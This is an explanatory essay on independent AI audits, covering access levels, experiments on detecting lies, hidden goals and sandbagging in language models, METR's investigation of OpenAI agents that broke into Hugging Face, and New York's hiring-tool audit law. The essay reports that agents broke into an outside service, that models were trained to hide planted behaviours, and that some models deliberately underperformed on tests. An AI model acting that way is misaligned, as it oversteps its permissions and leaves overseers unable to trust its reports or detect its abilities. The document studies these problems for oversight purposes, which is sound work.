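In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026)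 reports that both companies privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Two measures under discussion would have company employees watch the evaluators work and stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

Barring auditors from working for two companies at once seems a fair condition for access. What auditors may publish is harder to settle, because the details a company considers secret can be the same ones an auditor needs to explain a risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. That would inform people who can act on the findings, but everyone else would have to trust that the redactions hid nothing important.

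### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. Queries can therefore reveal faults but can't prove there are none. The auditor also can't test the model separately from the filters around it, which makes it hard to tell which part failed.

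With access to the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures. The auditor can also study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' political views. From replies alone, an auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. With internal access, the auditor can test whether the model's internal state reveals the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, the model probably can't adapt its answers to them. (The auditor's test could also simply be too weak to find the information.)

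Cen and Alur say an audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives direct evidence about the system and works for any type of model. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, since an audit can need more than the minimum.

Casper and colleagues also have a good reply to companies that refuse all access in order to protect trade secrets. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could bind them, as they already bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, because rivals regularly try to hire them.

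They argue for deeper access mainly from what each technique can do. An auditor can't tell from this how much deeper access would improve a particular audit, or whether more queries would help as much.

### Three audits with known answers

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how access, data and computing power limit an audit. They trained neural networks to act as auditors in three tasks, and varied the information available to each network, the number of queries it had and its size.

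| | Fairness gap | Substituted answer | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the company return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Least access | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
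| Additional access | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Raw score, then three hidden layers | Word probabilities, then six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the auditor's network | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A hidden layer is one of the steps between a neural network's input and its output. The auditor's network first received data from the layers closest to the output, then from those closer to the input.

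#### Fairness gaps

More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's network had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is statistically expected, because the random error in the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Going from 4 queries to 100 should make the error about five times smaller.

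#### Substituted answers

In the second task, a dishonest company receives a query but returns the model's response to another input. Suppose a regulator asks how a lender's model treats a certain applicant. The lender could send back the decision for a similar applicant who got the opposite result.

Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing (AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of how many queries they made or how large their network was, because a "yes" contains no information about which applicant received it. Access to the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers discard.

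Together these gains raise the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes audits with a single query per model, and more data helped up to about 100 queries. The simulated company was only partly dishonest, because it substituted the input but handed over the real internal data from running the substitute. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers would be harder than faking one answer, but they didn't test it.

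#### Lies

The third task used existing transcripts in which language models judged whether a statement was true. Some of the models were told to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if one of these models gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

| What the auditor had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
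| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer improved the audit slightly more than 2,900 additional transcripts did. Further layers added 0.01 or less on average, and a network 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A company that wants to protect its secrets could therefore share one layer and still give the audit most of the benefit. However, the benefit varied by model. With only the text of replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, and Mistral's kept rising as the auditor saw more layers.

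The auditors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, or making false claims about the model itself. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models chose a wrong answer under similar pressure, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. With more transcripts of the original kind of lie, the auditors usually did slightly worse on new kinds.

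One likely reason is that the hidden layers partly reflected the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would have a good detector of models told to lie, which is not the main worry about a deployed chatbot. The 0.67 is a better guide to real audits, though even that may be too high for lies that nobody has collected examples of.

#### How far the results apply

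The classifiers in the first two tasks took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters, and the data were synthetic. The auditor's network could be more than 200 times as large as the model it audited. It would be far smaller than a commercial language model, so these two tasks may be little help in estimating how much computing power an audit of one needs.

The fairness figures also come from the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, but a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. A better audit method, though, might achieve more with the same resources. The general finding is more convincing than the exact numbers because it has a clear explanation. Internal access helps when the outputs don't contain the answer, and more queries help when they do.

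### Searching for something hidden on purpose

Goyal and colleagues also mention a 2025 auditing game in which teams searched a language model for an aim that researchers had planted. A team with the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the team that could only send queries did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, though it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

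Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

Using only ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No tool for inspecting or changing the model's internals did as well, and one reduced success to 22.3%. The agent sometimes ignored useful evidence from a tool or couldn't separate it from noise.

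This is real but limited evidence against the view that deeper access makes an audit better. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a skilled person might use the internal tools better. The agent also had no access to the training data. The best "black-box" tool needs a way of prompting that ordinary chatbots don't offer, so an outsider with a normal account couldn't have used it.

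#### False alarms

In both of these tests, the auditors knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included harmless models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test to hide an ability. Another team tried to identify which ones.

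After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got by flagging every model.

Retraining was still useful, because a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. The models were also unusually hard to audit, because the team that made them was trying to fool the auditors.

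#### What planted faults can measure

Planted faults let researchers measure a detection rate, but that rate depends on how they planted the faults. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, the best tool found up to 86.6% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing those behaviours. It helped much less when models had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these planted faults accidental ones would resemble.

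Planted faults are less useful for judging coverage, because the results depend on which 14 behaviours the researchers chose to plant. One tool gave the agent results from 106 standard test scenarios, mostly about serious sabotage. With this tool, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, down from 60.

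### When auditors don't see the real system

The results of a black-box audit match how a system behaves in practice only if the company treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's, although Cen and Alur write that the match is guaranteed. Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows the test questions could correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. A company could also give auditors a different version of the model, even unintentionally, because a developer interface can differ from the public product.

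Different kinds of access protect against different versions of this problem. An auditor who uses ordinary accounts without identifying themselves can check whether the public gets the same answers. Internal access makes it harder to substitute answers, as Goyal and colleagues' second task showed, but doesn't prove that the model being audited is the one the public uses. To prove that, the auditor needs records of which version the company deployed and when, and a way to check them. Because audits at Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance levels are not yet feasible, every auditor has to trust the company to some extent.

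### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It illustrates these limits and describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two of the three researchers came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They made three visits totalling six days and accepted no payment.

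The seven agreed questions included one that OpenAI had requested. They covered what the agents did and why, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem.

#### What the researchers could see

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine staff members in some depth and eventually got most of the relevant transcripts. OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either, so the investigators could study what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same in other circumstances.

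For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts selected this way can show how the attack worked, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents held back. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The new data changed the researchers' understanding. Until the third visit, for example, they had mistaken the name of a leading agent for a phase of a project.

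They also checked whether the set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check was better at detecting accidental gaps than an attempt to hide something.

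#### Computing power and publication

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse them, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. If the average transcript had five million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would have taken almost three hours at the original limit and about 16 minutes at the raised limit.

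The AI agents that did most of this reading made mistakes, and in one case missed a large amount of data. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. More computing power let them cover more material but didn't make the analysis more reliable.

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the researchers' private report had more than 100. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but admits that some of its decisions about drafting and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators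 in future. The researchers had refused payment, but they were still not fully independent because they needed companies to give them access.

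## Audits required by law and what follows from their findings

The researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents could do so only because the company invited them. A law can require companies to allow audits, but lawmakers then have to decide which systems need one, who picks the auditor and what happens if the audit finds a problem.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to study the law closely.

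### What New York requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this definition if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
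- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

These tests depend on how an employer uses the software, so if two employers run the same model, only one may need an audit. A company that officially treats a score as one factor among several can fall outside the law even if its recruiters nearly always follow the score. Wilson and colleagues' experiment showed that people tend to follow even biased recommendations, so a tool outside the law could still largely determine who gets an interview.

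An employer with a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor reports each group's impact ratio. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

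The median may be far from the cut-off that an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The required audit would report only the impact ratio at the median, which is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so no audit result counts as a fail, and it doesn't require an employer to fix a biased tool. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for not auditing a tool or not publishing the summary. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a low published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer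 with a bad result may therefore find it safer to risk the fine than to publish.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published any.

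Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only 9 low ratios among 386 (2.3%) in an earlier set of reports. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of individual ratios. The earlier set had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios were low at random, about half of such reports would contain at least one. The law doesn't require a significance test, so some low ratios may be due to chance.

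The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. When an employer has too little real hiring data, the auditor may use "test data" instead, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number function. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither audit could have detected bias in the tool's actual use.

Three-quarters of the reports used real hiring data, but auditors may pool data from many employers and jobs. The pymetrics study showed that pooling can hide adverse impact in individual jobs. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. In 62% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify which job the employer used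 the tool for.

#### How missing data could reverse a pass

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Suppose a group has *n* applicants of known race, of whom the tool selected *k*, and another *x* applicants didn't give their race. If all *x* belonged to the group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

*k* / (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

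For example, a tool might select 500 of 1,000 White applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants, while 200 other applicants don't give their race. The table would still show a White selection rate of 50%.

| Assumption about the 200 | Black selection rate | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 180/400 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All Black, none selected | 180/600 = 30% | 0.60 |
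| Same racial mix as the other applicants, none of the 57 Black people selected | 180/457 = 39% | 0.79 |
| All Black, all selected | 380/600 = 63% | 1.27 |

The published ratio of 0.90 could fall below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold even under the milder assumption in the third row. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same calculation to the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder one.

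Both percentages assume that the tool rejected every missing member of the group, so they don't estimate how many tools discriminate. But they show that many published passes are inconclusive. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many people of unknown race the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the tool had selected 96 of the 200, at most 104 of the missing people could be rejected Black applicants, and the worst case would rise from 0.60 to 0.71.

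### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers.

This isn't necessarily mass evasion. Some employers may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover how they use it. Others may have sent their notices by email, posted the report somewhere hard to find, or broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

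Null compliance also makes the published results unrepresentative. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios, though they couldn't find out why. This evidence only suggests that employers hide bad results, but it is enough to rule out using the published ratios to judge how fair the city's hiring tools are overall.

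Some employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that helps applicants depends on the recruiters who make the decisions instead, and the law doesn't require audits of those recruiters.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the agency had detected about 6% of them.

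The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement.)

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is weak because the agency would receive few complaints whether or not employers complied, since its hotline was faulty and job seekers had no way to know which tools the law covers.

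Enforcement of Local Law 144 may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency enforcing it has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. But stricter enforcement would mainly produce more and better reports, because the law doesn't forbid using a tool with a bad audit result.

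### Mandates elsewhere

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors much more access. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year and let the auditor see all relevant data and enter their premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommended measures or explain why it won't. The company still chooses its auditor, so Birhane and colleagues classify these auditors as internal.

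The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company can put a high-risk system on the market. For most of the uses it lists, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028.

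| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Guaranteed access | What a bad finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | The employer | None specified | Publication of the ratios |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | All relevant data and premises | A public response, and possibly a separate investigation by regulators |
| AI Act, most high-risk uses | No outside auditor | Not applicable | The provider must fix the system before selling it |

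The United States has no comparable federal mandate. Instead, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement carries out voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check.

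### What an audit of a frontier developer could establish

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more detailed plan for auditing such companies. Its four assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly covers particular systems | Best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
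| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and more systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at level 1.

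They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier internal model with access to more tools. It may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that someone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. An auditor who tested only the chatbot would miss both problems.

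The levels would help customers and regulators avoid reading too much into a clean report. A law based on the proposal would still need to specify the consequences of a bad report, because the levels would not force a company to act on it.

### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues looked for consequences across a wide range of audits. They collected 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022, along with examples from journalists, civil society groups, regulators, consultancies and law firms. They sorted the academic papers into four main types:

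- audits of a product, model or algorithm
- audits of a dataset
- "ecosystem" audits of the people and institutions around a system, such as workshops with families affected by child welfare software
- commentary on auditing itself, including proposals for new methods.

Birhane and colleagues say that consequences of audits such as a redesign, a recall or a ban are fairly uncommon. Their search is a reasonable guide to computing research, but it left out general journals such as *Science*, which published Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the healthcare algorithm. It also ended before New York's law took effect.

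#### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known audit that led to change is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The software misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

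Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved a lot, and all three did better in the follow-up than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't tested. This is good evidence that public criticism made companies fix the problem, but it isn't conclusive. Amazon and Kairos may have improved too, since they have no earlier results for comparison. The follow-up also used the same photographs as the first audit, so a company could have tuned its software to do well on them.

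Lower error rates also didn't satisfy critics who objected to facial analysis itself. In 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the gender-guessing feature. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the protests make it hard to tell how much the audits contributed to these decisions.

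More recent audits have also had consequences. LAION withdrew its dataset after Thiel's search, and Amsterdam ended its welfare fraud pilot after its own tests. In both cases, the auditor found a specific problem and the organisation responsible could act on it. An impact ratio from a pooled New York audit rarely shows which job has the problem or which employer should fix it.

### When the audited company pays

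An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor under the New York law that declared whether tools had "passed" its own standards, even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may have published only the passes.

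Environmental auditing provides much stronger evidence. Esther Duflo and colleagues' *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), which Wright and colleagues cite, reports an experiment at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid its auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

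These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the rechecking mattered most. A city could apply all three to AI audits by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors itself and having a second auditor recheck a sample of reports. Rechecking is easiest when the second auditor can get the original data, which New York's published summaries don't include.

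Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but with more supervision than before. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, a 2002 US law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies they audit. It also created a board that inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

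The Comptroller's audit in New York, a small example of what a second check can achieve, found problems in both the employers' reports and the city's review of them.

### Do audits protect harmful systems?

Critics argue that audits can do harm by making a bad system look legitimate, which is often called audit-washing. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that a company can use an audit to protect itself legally and to give regulators a reason not to look further, while it keeps using the system. People affected by the system then find it harder to object, because the company can reply that an expert has already examined their concerns.

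The New York audits provide some support for this. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. The case studies in *Fairness Audits as Theater* are less reliable. The paper states that Amazon kept its biased hiring algorithm in use after an internal audit, but Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had scrapped it. The paper also offers no evidence that regulators or the public scrutinise audited systems less.

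Defenders of mandatory audits can reply that outsiders would have known even less about these tools without Local Law 144, since its critics rely on evidence the law produced. Gerchick and colleagues could expose random test data and missing applicants only because employers had to publish audit results. The city agency chose the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of published audits kept by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the Comptroller then used the same companies to show how poor that review was.

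This reply is a convincing defence of disclosure, but it doesn't show that job applicants are better off. Researchers and officials used the evidence to criticise the audits and the enforcement. Job seekers were supposed to use it to avoid biased tools, but Wright and colleagues' trained students often couldn't find it in half an hour.

ICLR Blogposts suggests a rule that would make it harder to use an audit as cover. A company could not deploy a system without a written justification if one group's false positive rate was more than 20% higher than other groups'. The threshold is debatable, and employers rarely have the outcome data to calculate false positive rates. But New York could apply the same idea to impact ratios by requiring any employer that reports a ratio below 0.8 to justify the tool in writing or stop using it.
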